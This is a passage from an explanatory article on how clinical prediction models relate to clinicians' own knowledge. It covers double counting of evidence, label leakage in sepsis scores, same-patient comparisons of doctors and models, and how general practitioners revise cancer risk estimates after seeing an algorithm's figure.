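But AUROC measures only ranking, and double counting mainly distorts the size of the risks. Suppose 1,000 people have a hip X-ray and 30 have a fracture. Of these 1,000, 100 are elderly people who fell, and 15 of them have a fracture. The other 900 also have 15 fractures between them. An image score that has picked up only age and falls, much like the New York model, gives 15% to the first group and 1.7% to the second, and both figures are right. A doctor who takes the score as new evidence and multiplies by the effect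 of age and the fall again ends up with these risks:

| Group | Patients | Fractures | Correct risk | Risk after double counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly, with a fall | 100 | 15 | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 15 | 1.7% | 0.9% |

The elderly patients still rank above everyone else, so the AUROC is 0.71 in both columns. But the doctor now expects 50 fractures in a group that has 15, and she underestimates the risk for the other 900 patients. If she orders an MRI whenever the predicted risk passes 20%, she will scan all 100 elderly patients, although their correct risks are all below 20%.

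The simulated clinician lost a little AUROC because the overlap varied from patient to patient, which changed how some patients were ranked. Like AUROC, the precision-recall curves that Badgeley and colleagues also reported depend only on ranking. The gaps of 0.01 and 0.02 are therefore evidence about how well patients were ranked, and give very little indication of how far wrong a real doctor's probabilities would be.

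The researchers accept that a model acting on its own may benefit from using such variables. For software that advises a doctor, they favour joint models that show how much each part contributes. The software could show, for example, how much risk it had added because a woman was past the menopause, and her doctor could then reduce that amount if she was on hormone replacement therapy.

### Test orders as a record of suspicion

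Patient data and hospital-process data are easier to separate in laboratory records than in X-rays, because laboratory records store a test's result and the time it was ordered in separate fields. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared the two as predictors of three-year survival in 669,452 patients who had attended two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006. For each of 272 common tests, one set of models used the result and any "high" or "low" flag, while another used the hour and day of the week of the order and the time since the last test of the same kind. Both also used age, sex and race.

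The hour at which a white blood cell count is ordered reflects a doctor's worry. The count often rises during an infection, yet 91.4% of patients with an abnormally high count at 4 pm survived, compared with 85.4% of those with a normal count at 4 am. Survival also varied with the time since the previous test. It was 95.3% after a high count that came at least a year later, but 78.9% after a normal count that came within a day.

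For 233 of the 272 tests, whether a test was ordered was associated with survival, regardless of the result. Patients with an order usually did worse, but orders for 22 tests, including cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen, were associated with better survival because doctors order them at routine check-ups. An order can therefore be a sign of good health or of a doctor's concern, and a model will learn whichever is true in the hospital that supplied its training data.

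In models by Agniel and colleagues that used two consecutive tests per patient, timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests where either helped. With only one test per patient, the two were about even. The result or its flag was the best single predictor for 126 of 248 tests, and the hour or day was best for 118. Most of timing's advantage therefore came from the interval between tests, which makes sense because a doctor who repeats a test within hours is usually watching the patient closely.

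The models were deliberately simple and used one kind of test at a time, whereas a doctor reads many results together. The study does not show that timing would predict better than a full set of results, and for 127 of the 210 tests with a repeat, the best model used both timing and results. Some results also vary over the day for biological reasons, and this variation is hard to separate from the effects of hospital routine. Researchers have also mistaken the effects of hospital practice for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes how researchers first took a 24-hour pattern in the blood glucose of critically ill patients for a biological rhythm. Later work traced at least part of the pattern to staff taking more samples from sicker patients.

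Developers can't always remove this information by deleting the order times, because the amount of data also hints at how sick a patient is. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia and found that the severely ill had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthy. Filling in the missing results may not hide this information either. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that fills in missing results for 39 blood measurements, and its developers acknowledge that some information about which tests doctors ordered still gets through. They ran separate analyses to measure how much it contributes.

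In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on 42.9 million American hospital admissions using only administrative data: demographic details, information available at admission, and charges from the first day. A charge shows that somebody ordered a scan or gave a drug, but not what the scan found. The models had no laboratory results or vital signs, but they still reached an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days.

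These figures come close to those of published models that used complete medical records. *Behind the paper*, a commentary on the study, reports an average of 120 pieces of information per patient for the study's models and 217,000 for the published ones. It gives the example of troponin, a blood test for damage to the heart muscle. Doctors order it when they already suspect a heart attack, so the order alone predicts the diagnosis.

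When the researchers applied the hospital-wide models to heart-attack patients only, the models did significantly worse than ones trained on heart-attack patients alone. The researchers take this as a sign that much of the original accuracy came from recognising which diagnosis the doctors had made, which can't help distinguish between patients who all have the same diagnosis.

The match with the published models doesn't prove that those models also depended on doctors' actions, because two models can reach the same AUROC in different ways. The published models also came from other hospitals and other patients. And charges reflect patients' condition as well as doctors' opinions, since a patient on a ventilator on the first day is very ill. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues say only that models with similar accuracy "may" depend on doctors' actions. They sensibly propose that developers who claim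 that a model gives doctors new information should show that it predicts better than a model trained on the doctors' actions alone.

### Sepsis scores before and after doctors act

This problem is worse for sepsis models because they update their scores throughout a hospital stay, while staff are ordering tests and treatments. Researchers call it label leakage when a model's data contain traces of the answer it is supposed to predict. If the software raises a patient's sepsis score after a doctor has started antibiotics for suspected sepsis, the score will look accurate in a later study even though it came too late to warn the doctor.

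The best-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems supplies with its electronic record software. Its first version was a regression formula that gave a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The two sides had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, and Epic had relied on billing codes.

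Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed how much timing matters in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, which used 77,582 hospitalisations at the same centre between 2018 and 2020. Of these, 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. The researchers used the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a stand-in for clinical recognition. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. A national quality measure rewards American hospitals for acting early.

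The researchers gave each hospital stay the highest score the model had produced up to a cut-off time, and moved the cut-off earlier. Positive predictive value and sensitivity are calculated at Michigan's alert threshold, a score of 6.

| Scores included | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
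| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The same software on the same patients looks very good in the first row and useless in the last. In the last row, only 5% of alerts were right, and since 4.9% of all patients had sepsis, an alert gave staff practically no information. The AUROC was 0.53 using only scores from before the blood culture order, and 0.61 using only scores from before any order for fluids. Doctors tend to order blood cultures when they strongly suspect an infection, so the lower AUROC before those orders fits the idea that the model's accuracy depended partly on doctors' suspicion.

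Early scores may also be less accurate because they rest on less data. The typical septic patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the sepsis criteria were met. To test this explanation, Kamran and colleagues divided the patients into five groups by how many orders they had at the first sign of treatment. In every group, the model did worse before treatment than before the criteria were met, so a shortage of data can't explain the whole gap. But the gap narrowed as the number of orders rose, so the shortage probably explains part of it.

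Kamran and colleagues also built a comparison model that used no clinician orders, only vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and information from past visits. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 before the sepsis criteria to 0.51 before treatment, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. If the comparison is fair, more than half of the drop in Epic's model came from the difficulty of predicting sepsis so early, rather than from its use of orders. Kamran and colleagues attribute the decline to both causes. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said only that the team "suspect" some of the data encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

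A model that has lost all its information should score 0.5, so 0.47 is odd. Taking the highest score for each patient may be responsible. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, which leaves time for about 15 scores. Patients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours, enough for more than 250. If the study counted all of those, the patients without sepsis had many more opportunities to reach a high score by chance, which would lower the AUROC for both models. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many researchers evaluate these models per patient in this way and calls for a more comprehensive approach. The fall from 0.87 is too large for this to explain all of it, but the direction of the change deserves more weight than the exact value in the last row.

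The study comes from a single medical centre and tested only two models, and experts still disagree about how to define sepsis. An order is also an imperfect sign that a doctor has recognised sepsis. In 47% of cases the first sign was a lactate test, which a doctor may order as a precaution without having sepsis in mind. Kamran and colleagues go too far in saying that none of the whole-stay predictions were clinically meaningful, because a score that rises after the order may still alert a colleague on the next shift or show the first doctor that she should be more concerned. The study does establish that the AUROC of 0.87 was not evidence of early warning.

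### What later versions and evaluations add

These results describe software that Epic has since replaced. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that version 2 came out in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using a single formula, and each hospital trains it on its own patients, which should help with differences between hospitals. It also uses a newer clinical definition of sepsis. Its inputs still include the medicines staff have given and the procedures they have performed, so doctors' suspicions can still affect the score.

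The reported accuracy of version 2 is much higher. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and reports AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. It also found large differences between institutions, a low positive predictive value and a heavy alert burden, and recommends that each hospital test the model locally. Version 2 may well be better, but version 1 also reached 0.87 when researchers used scores from the whole stay. An AUROC in this range is therefore good evidence of early warning only if it is based on scores from before treatment.

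Averages over many studies are also hard to interpret when the studies use different cut-offs. TechTarget reports on a review by Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, of 22 external tests of Epic's prediction tools, found in a search of papers up to August 2025. The Epic Sepsis Model had an average AUROC of 0.65, and none of the tools averaged more than 0.79. Published AUROCs for version 1 of the sepsis model alone range from 0.47 to 0.83. Some of that spread reflects real differences between hospitals, but Kamran and colleagues got an even wider spread from a single set of patients by moving the cut-off.

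### A score for patients whom doctors already suspect

The Sepsis ImmunoScore avoids part of this problem because doctors order it for patients they already suspect have an infection (Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, 2024, *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*). The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in April 2024, making it the first AI tool for sepsis to receive this authorisation. Everyone in the study had a blood culture order, so the order could not raise one patient's score above another's. For this one process variable, that has the same effect as the matching used by Badgeley and colleagues.

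The developers also kept treatments and doctors' opinions out of the model, which uses 22 inputs drawn from age, vital signs and blood results. The most influential is procalcitonin, a substance that rises in serious bacterial infections. Doctors often don't have this result when they first form a view of the patient, and in those cases the score gives them new information.

In 698 patients from hospitals that had played no part in its development, the ImmunoScore had an AUROC of 0.81. It sorts patients into four bands, each with a likelihood ratio:

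| Band | Patients | With sepsis within 24 hours | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 232 | 3.0% | 0.1 |
| Medium | 157 | 12.7% | 0.5 |
| High | 276 | 36.6% | 2.1 |
| Very high | 33 | 69.7% | 8.3 |

The AUROC of 0.81 isn't directly comparable with the figures for Epic's model, which monitors every patient on a ward. About two-thirds of the septic patients in this group, 99 of 151, already had sepsis when doctors first assessed them, so the score mostly confirmed a condition that was already present. For the 52 who developed it later, the AUROC was 0.76 (confidence interval 0.68 to 0.84). The very high band contains only 33 people, and its likelihood ratio could plausibly be anything from 4 to 17. Several of the researchers work for Prenosis, which helped fund the study. The study did not examine whether the score changed what doctors did.

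Bhargava and colleagues recommend that doctors combine the band with their own assessment in "a Bayesian approach", but this could lead doctors to count the same signs twice. Suppose a doctor notices fast breathing and low blood pressure and puts the risk of sepsis at 40%. The score then falls in the very high band, which has a likelihood ratio of 8.3. If she multiplies her odds by 8.3, she reaches 85%. But breathing rate and systolic blood pressure are the second and third most influential inputs to the score, so she has counted them twice. Among patients who already have both signs, the ratio is probably lower than 8.3. If her patients resemble those in the study, she would do better to start from the 70% observed in that band and adjust it only for what the 22 inputs leave out, such as mottled skin or a recent operation.

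## What same-patient comparisons show about clinicians' own knowledge

Record audits can show how much of a score comes from facts that clinicians already had. To find out what clinicians know that a score leaves out, researchers need the clinicians' predictions. In a same-patient comparison, a clinician predicts each patient's outcome without seeing the model's prediction, and the researchers later check both against what happened. They then fit a formula that combines the two predictions and test whether it predicts outcomes better than either alone.

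### Survival of seriously ill patients

Knaus, Harrell and colleagues (1995), in *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model*, compared a model's survival estimates with physicians' estimates for the same seriously ill adults at five American academic hospitals. They built the model on 4,301 patients and tested it on another 4,028. It estimated each patient's chance of surviving 180 days. Its inputs were diagnosis, age, days in hospital before the study, the presence of cancer, neurological function, and 11 physiological measurements from the third day of the study. Interviewers asked the physicians for their own estimates that same day.

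In the second group of patients, the model had an AUROC of 0.78. The physicians ranked patients equally well, but their probabilities were slightly less well calibrated. Combining the model's and physicians' predictions raised the AUROC to 0.82. The combination was also better at identifying patients who were very likely to live or very likely to die.

Such a gain suggests that clinicians have private information. For example, model A's predictions don't distinguish between the 200 emergency patients it gave a 30% risk of sepsis. If a doctor gives higher estimates to the 50 who recently had surgery, a formula that includes her estimates can raise the risk for those patients and lower it for the rest. She can sort patients with identical inputs better than chance only if she knows something about them that the inputs leave out.

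But a real model may use its inputs poorly. A doctor who weighs the same facts better would then improve the combined prediction without having any extra information. Even when the doctor does have information the model lacks, it may still be in the hospital's records. The SUPPORT model used 16 inputs, so some of what the physicians added could have come from old test results or drug charts that a larger model could also have used.

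The 0.82 also doesn't show that the physicians could have reached 0.82 by looking at the model's prediction. Researchers fit the weights in such a formula to patients whose outcomes they know, and apply the same weights to everyone. If physicians' estimates tend to be too high, the formula lowers them. A physician rarely has a record of her own past errors. She would also have to work out how far the model's prediction overlaps with what she already knows, and many of Enke and Zimmermann's students failed to correct for such overlap in a much simpler task.

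### Where combining helped and where it did not

*Assessing and combining repeated prognosis of physicians and temporal models* reports a similar result for daily predictions of death in intensive care. Depending on the day, physicians had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.79, and models that used only objective data had 0.71 to 0.74. Models that also received the physicians' predictions reached 0.80 to 0.83. These models also had a lower average squared error than the physicians alone (0.13 to 0.16, compared with 0.15 to 0.18).

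In a much larger study, adding nurses' predictions to a model's did not improve on the model alone. Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, asked triage nurses in six emergency departments to predict which patients would need a hospital bed. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, more than 500 nurses took part, the study covered nearly 50,000 visits, and the model was trained on over a million earlier ones. A summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and identified 64.8% of the admissions. The model was right 85.4% of the time and identified 70.8%.

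The nurses' accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because their figures imply that the hospitals admitted only about 20% of these patients. Predicting that nobody would be admitted would have been right about 80% of the time. The lack of a gain may have several causes. A triage nurse spends only a few minutes with a patient and probably enters much of what she notices in the record, where a model can use it. A yes-or-no prediction also doesn't show whether she was nearly certain or only leaning one way. The SUPPORT physicians, by contrast, estimated survival for patients who had been in hospital for days.

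Surgeons seem to fall in between. Yang, Mullan and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*, reviewed 34 studies, covering 33,657 patients, of predictions surgeons made by "gestalt", which means weighing up the case mentally without a scoring tool. For deaths soon after an operation, the surgeons' AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.90, and in every study at least one scoring tool ranked patients better. The surgeons also tended to overestimate the danger. In a study of 5,099 heart patients, 3% of whom died within 30 days, the surgeons' average prediction was 1.64 times the true rate and the tool's was 1.30 times. Yet Yang and colleagues found that tools that included the surgeon's own estimate performed best.

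The studies differed too much for Yang and colleagues to pool their results. In seven of the nine studies on deaths, the investigators had chosen which tools to test. In another, they tested a tool on the same group of patients they had used to build it, which probably made it seem more accurate than it was. The review is therefore better evidence that surgeons' estimates contain useful information than of how much they add.

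The way researchers present the patients also matters. In *Artificial intelligence-based prediction model for surgical site infection in metastatic spinal disease*, five experienced surgeons used only anonymous profiles to estimate infection risk for 100 patients. The profiles listed demographic details, laboratory values, cancer history and the planned operation. Like the comparisons that Meehl collected, this design compares how well clinicians and models weigh recorded facts. It can't show what surgeons learn from examining a patient.

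### Comparing patients with identical inputs

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for private information that compares doctors' decisions about patients with the same recorded inputs. The test does not depend on how good any model is.

They applied it to 3,617 patients who came to one of three hospitals with acute bleeding in the stomach or bowel. To help emergency doctors decide whether to admit such patients, guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses blood urea, haemoglobin, blood pressure, pulse, heart failure, liver disease, black stools, fainting and sex. Patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The score does not include blood-thinning drugs, which make severe bleeding more likely and which a doctor can ask about.

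Alur and colleagues treated each admission as a prediction of an adverse outcome, which they defined as urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of patients had an adverse outcome. The table compares the doctors with simple rules that admit everyone above a given score.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Adverse outcomes admitted | Other patients sent home |
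|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The last rule is hardly usable, because it sends home 27% of the patients who go on to have an adverse outcome. But the rules with lower thresholds miss only slightly more of these patients than the doctors do, and they lead to fewer unnecessary admissions. A doctor who admits too many patients overall may still know which of two patients with the same score is in more danger, even though the doctors seem to have little to offer when judged by accuracy alone.

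The test pairs patients who match on all nine inputs. For each pair, a computer swaps the doctors' two decisions with 50% probability. It then counts the wrong decisions in the shuffled data, and repeats the procedure 1,000 times. If the doctors used only the nine inputs, the two decisions in a pair are interchangeable, and the real data should contain about as many errors as the shuffled data. The p-value is the share of shuffles with fewer errors than the real data, with ties broken at random.

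A pair is informative only if the doctors admitted just one of the two patients and just one had the adverse outcome. Otherwise, swapping the doctors' decisions leaves the number of errors unchanged. Of 1,000 exactly matched pairs, 44 met both conditions. In 42 of these, the doctors had admitted the patient who went on to have the adverse outcome and sent the other one home. In the other two, they had done the reverse. When Alur and colleagues used only 100 pairs, the count was five to one, which chance would match about 6% of the time. With 500 pairs or more, the p-value was below 0.001.

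This is very strong evidence that the doctors knew something that the nine inputs did not contain, but the measured benefit is small. Random swapping would add an average of 40 errors among the 2,000 patients in those 1,000 pairs, or two percentage points. The doctors may know more than this suggests, because they admitted so many patients that they seldom made different decisions about two matched ones, which left few pairs that could reveal their knowledge.

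Some of this knowledge could be easy to add to a formula. For instance, the score sorts haemoglobin into bands, while a doctor sees the exact value. Alur and colleagues got similar results with other versions of the inputs, but a model that used the full medical record might leave doctors with less to add. A hospital could check this by pairing patients who get the same risk from its own model. Alur and colleagues describe a positive result as a necessary condition for people and algorithms to do better together. It isn't enough by itself, because someone still has to find a way to use what the doctors know.

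Their test also assumes that the doctors' decisions do not affect the outcomes. If admission itself makes an urgent procedure more likely, the test wrongly counts the resulting procedures as evidence of the doctor's foresight. At these hospitals a specialist, rather than the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure, which should reduce this problem.

### Outcomes known only for some patients

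Same-patient comparisons are much harder when doctors' decisions determine whose outcomes are known, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, and doctors test for a blocked heart artery only in the 200 who look pale and sweaty. Of those 200, 60 have a blockage. Of the 800 untested patients, 24 also have one, but nobody finds out. A model trained on the test results will give all 1,000 patients a risk of 30%, although the true figure is 8.4% overall and 3% among the untested. A researcher who trusts the model will conclude that doctors neglected 800 high-risk patients, when the doctors actually made good use of signs that weren't in the records.

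The problem also affects comparisons of surgeons with scoring tools, since only people who have an operation can die from one. A surgeon who declines to operate because a patient looks too frail has used her own knowledge, but that patient is left out of the comparison. Survival studies such as SUPPORT avoid this because researchers can establish who died whatever the doctors decided. Predictions can still influence outcomes in these studies, because a physician who expects a patient to die may treat him less aggressively.

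Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) designed their study, *Diagnosing Physician Error*, around selective labels, using records of 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors tested for a blocked coronary artery in 2.9% of visits, either with a stress test or by passing an instrument into the heart's arteries, and 14.6% of the tested patients then had a stent or bypass operation. Their model predicted who would test positive from 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived, including the main symptom and two years of earlier results.

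Among patients whom doctors did test, the researchers could compare predictions directly with results. They estimated that testing cost $89,714 per year of life gained on average, but $1,352,466 in the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk. About 62% of tests were wasteful by the usual standard, costing more than $150,000 per year of life gained.

Doctors tested only 38.3% of patients in the highest-risk group. They may have overlooked the others, or they may have had information that the model lacked. The held-out data contained 266 positive tests. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied that testing the untested high-risk patients would find another 2,738, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered implausible. Doctors had seen electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), which the model did not include. When the researchers added these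 recordings for the patients who had them, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients and for every one of the highest-risk untested patients. The doctors' additional information therefore often justified their decision not to test.

Clinicians' own knowledge did not justify all of their decisions not to test. Because untested patients had no results to check, the researchers counted how many died, had dangerous heart rhythms, or were diagnosed late with heart damage over the next 30 days. Guidelines suggest considering a test when the risk of such events is above 2%. In the two highest of ten risk groups, 8.26% of untested patients had at least one of these events.

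Even among high-risk patients who had neither a test nor an electrocardiogram, 4.3% had an adverse event, twice the guideline threshold. If doctors had recognised the danger but decided that these patients were too frail for treatment, they would normally still have ordered an electrocardiogram, which is cheap and harmless.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer got more direct evidence by comparing patients across shifts, because some shifts tested more patients than others regardless of who came in. On average, arriving during a high-testing shift made no measurable difference to patients' health, but for the highest-risk fifth, it lowered deaths over the following year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third. This comparison assumes that the shifts differed only in how much they tested, and it cannot show whether testing would benefit patients whom no shift would have tested. Still, it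 supports the other evidence that doctors overlooked some patients who needed a test.

### Facts that doctors see but misweigh

Mullainathan and Obermeyer also used their model to study which facts doctors relied on. They built a series of formulas, each with more variables than the last. The formula that best predicted whom doctors would test had 49 variables, while the one that best predicted a blockage had 224. The extra information in the longer formula predicted test results but was unrelated to doctors' decisions. The weights doctors gave the 49 variables followed the true risks reasonably well.

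Chest pain was an exception. At the same predicted risk, patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than others. Doctors also gave too much weight to age, sex and symptoms, especially those typical of a heart attack, and too little to earlier laboratory results and vital signs. If doctors' private information had justified the extra tests, patients with typical symptoms would have tested positive more often than the model predicted, but they did not. The researchers consider these findings suggestive, because factors missing from the data could be related to the ones they studied.

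A doctor at this hospital would therefore do well to adjust the model's risk for the electrocardiogram and the patient's appearance, but not for chest pain or old laboratory results. If she raises a low risk because the patient has chest pain, she counts the pain twice and also gives it too much weight.

### How well clinicians state a risk unaided

Any combination that starts from a clinician's own estimate also depends on how accurate that estimate is. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, gave 553 American primary-care clinicians four short cases and asked them to estimate the chance of disease before a test and after each possible result. Just over half of the clinicians were doctors still in training. A panel of physicians worked out the correct ranges from published research.

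| Condition | Median estimate before the test | Evidence | Median estimate after a positive test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% |
| Breast cancer | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% |
| Urinary infection | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% |

Morgan and colleagues calculated the likelihood ratio each clinician had implicitly used by dividing the clinician's odds after the test by the odds before it. For a positive urine culture, the median ratio was 9.0, the value the evidence supports. A ratio of 9 raises a risk of 1% to 8% and a risk of 20% to 69%. For the urine culture, almost all of the error came from the starting estimate. For the heart stress test, the clinicians also misjudged the test, using a median ratio of 21 when the evidence supports 2 to 2.7.

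Another question included all the numbers needed to calculate the risk. In it, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result in 5% of healthy people. Testing 1,000 people would produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease, but the median answer was 95%.

Errors of this size limit how much a good model can help a clinician who treats it as a second opinion. Suppose she puts the risk of urinary infection at 20%, and a well-calibrated model with the same facts gives 1%. If she averages the two, her estimate is 10.5%, still about ten times too high.

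Clinicians estimate risk better in some settings. In *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit*, four groups of physicians gave reasonably well-calibrated probabilities for real patients, and the most experienced did best overall. Intensive care physicians see many deaths and often learn the outcome soon, while a family doctor may diagnose only a few breast cancers a year. Morgan's clinicians were also answering a questionnaire about imaginary patients, so they may have made larger errors than they would in practice.

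Clinicians also do not always err in the same direction. Morgan's clinicians overestimated disease, and most of the surgeons in Yang's review overestimated deaths. Lamont and Christakis argued that physicians are systematically too optimistic about how long patients with terminal cancer will live. A SUPPORT investigator replied in a CancerNetwork commentary that this seemed to conflict with the experience in SUPPORT. A hospital that wants to correct its clinicians' estimates would therefore need to measure their errors separately for each kind of prediction.

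## How far clinicians move toward accurate predictions in experiments

Hospital records can show that doctors misjudge a risk, but researchers use experiments to test how the same doctors would respond to a better estimate. In these experiments, a clinician reads a case and estimates the risk, sees the model's estimate, and may then revise her own. The weight of advice is the share of the gap between her first estimate and the model's that she closes by revising.

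Psychologists have run many experiments like this, mostly with students answering general-knowledge questions or guessing quantities. In the first study to report the measure, the weights participants gave to advice were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3, and later studies of advice from other people rarely found weights near 0.5. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) tested whether doctors also hold on to their own estimates when the advice comes from a validated risk calculator.

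### General practitioners and a cancer calculator

The 157 participants were general practitioners (GPs) in England. Each judged 20 vignettes, short written descriptions of hypothetical patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. The advice came from QCancer, a calculator that estimates the probability of an undiagnosed cancer from a patient's age, risk factors and symptoms. The GPs knew it only as "the algorithm". The patients' risks ranged from 0.6% to 57%, with a median of about 4%.

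For each patient, GPs estimated how many of 100 such people had bowel cancer, gave the narrowest range they were almost certain contained that number, and stated how likely they were to refer the patient. They then saw the case again with QCancer's figure and their own answers. They had to retype their answers even if they wanted to keep them, so that nobody stuck with a first estimate just to save effort.

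The vignettes contained only facts that QCancer uses, apart from scene-setting details such as who had come with the patient. The right weight for the GPs to give QCancer's estimate was therefore 1, if QCancer is well calibrated. Pálfi and colleagues also put the best weight close to 1.

The GPs' first estimates differed from QCancer's by an average of 16.5 percentage points and were usually too high. After seeing QCancer's estimates, the GPs moved about 10 points towards them and ended 6.4 points away. The mean weight of advice was 0.54, one of the highest in this kind of research but still well short of 1, which would mean adopting QCancer's estimates completely.

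Few responses were close to that average. The GPs kept their original estimate in 29% of responses and adopted QCancer's figure in 27%, while only 12% of the weights fell between 0.4 and 0.6, or roughly midway between the two estimates. These percentages count responses, so the same GP may have adopted the figure for one patient and ignored it for the next. The use of whole numbers probably exaggerates the split too. A GP who typed 5 and then saw 4 could only keep 5 or switch to 4, for a weight of 0 or 1, though the choice makes almost no difference to the patient.

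The GPs in this experiment moved further toward the prediction as the gap between it and their own estimate grew. This held across the whole range of gaps, although each extra point of disagreement had slightly less effect. Some theories of persuasion predict instead that people reject advice far from their own view, and Pálfi and colleagues also cite a small study in which experienced GPs said they ignored a cancer calculator when it contradicted them. The average gap shrank by 61%, more than the mean weight of 0.54 would suggest. The mean weight counts every response equally, while the average gap depends mostly on large disagreements, so the GPs appear to have closed at least as large a share of the large gaps as of the small ones.

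Half of the GPs first read that researchers had built the algorithm from the records of 2.5 million patients and that it gave cancer patients higher risks than other patients about 90% of the time. In the main analysis, these GPs moved 0.4 points further toward the algorithm's estimate than the others did (confidence interval −1.2 to 1.9). A simpler analysis that did not adjust for the size of the gap found a difference of 1.4 points (p = 0.07). The experiment therefore detected no effect but can't rule out a small one. Most of the GPs already had a favourable view of such calculators, which left less room for this description to have an effect. The description also did not explain why the algorithm gave a particular patient a risk of 4% and not 20%.

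### More certainty without a new fact

The GPs also became a little more certain. The average width of their ranges fell from 18.5 points to 16.0 after they saw QCancer's figure. They narrowed the range in 41% of responses, widened it in 17%, and left it unchanged in the rest. QCancer's figure contained no new information about the patient, so they may have had no reason to be more certain.

But the range described uncertainty about how many of 100 similar patients have cancer. A GP who reads that a man of 65 has anaemia and has lost weight may not know whether 5 or 25 in 100 such patients have cancer. QCancer's figure uses only facts she already has, but it is strong evidence on that question because it comes from the records of many patients, so she can reasonably be more certain about the frequency. If the figure is 20%, though, she still can't know whether this man is one of the 20 in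 100 who have cancer.

The first ranges were also too narrow. A range of 18.5 points extends about 9 points on either side of its middle, but the average first estimate was 16.5 points from QCancer's. The final ranges extended 8 points on either side, and the average final estimate was 6.4 points away. These averages do not show how often a range contained QCancer's figure, but they suggest that the GPs' certainty was better justified after they revised their estimates. Some of the narrowing probably also occurred because most GPs lowered their estimates, and a range around 4% has less room to extend downwards than one around 20%.

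The ranges narrowed most when QCancer's figure was close to the GP's own, which is also defensible. The GP judges how much each symptom matters from training and practice, while QCancer's weightings come from records, so their agreement is some evidence that she weighed the facts well, though not a reason to raise her risk estimate. But a GP who estimates 20%, sees a QCancer figure of 4%, and narrows her range without changing her estimate has no good reason to be more certain.

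### From risk estimates to referrals

*Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022) reported the same GPs' referral decisions. The GPs rated how likely they were to refer on a five-point scale from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely", and they changed their answer in 26% of responses. They switched between referring and not referring in only 3%. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, uses a 3% risk of cancer as its threshold for urgent referral, meaning that a specialist should see the patient within two weeks. The share of decisions that fitted this threshold rose from 63% to 68% if "uncertain" responses count as wrong, and from 75% to 78% if they are left out.

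Large changes in estimated risk led to small changes in decisions, partly because the referral threshold is only 3%. Suppose a GP puts a patient's risk at 20% and then sees a prediction of 2%. If she moves 54% of the way toward it, she ends at about 10% and still refers. She would have to move more than 94% of the way to fall below the threshold. A GP who starts at 2% and sees a prediction of 20% needs to move only 6% of the way to rise above it.

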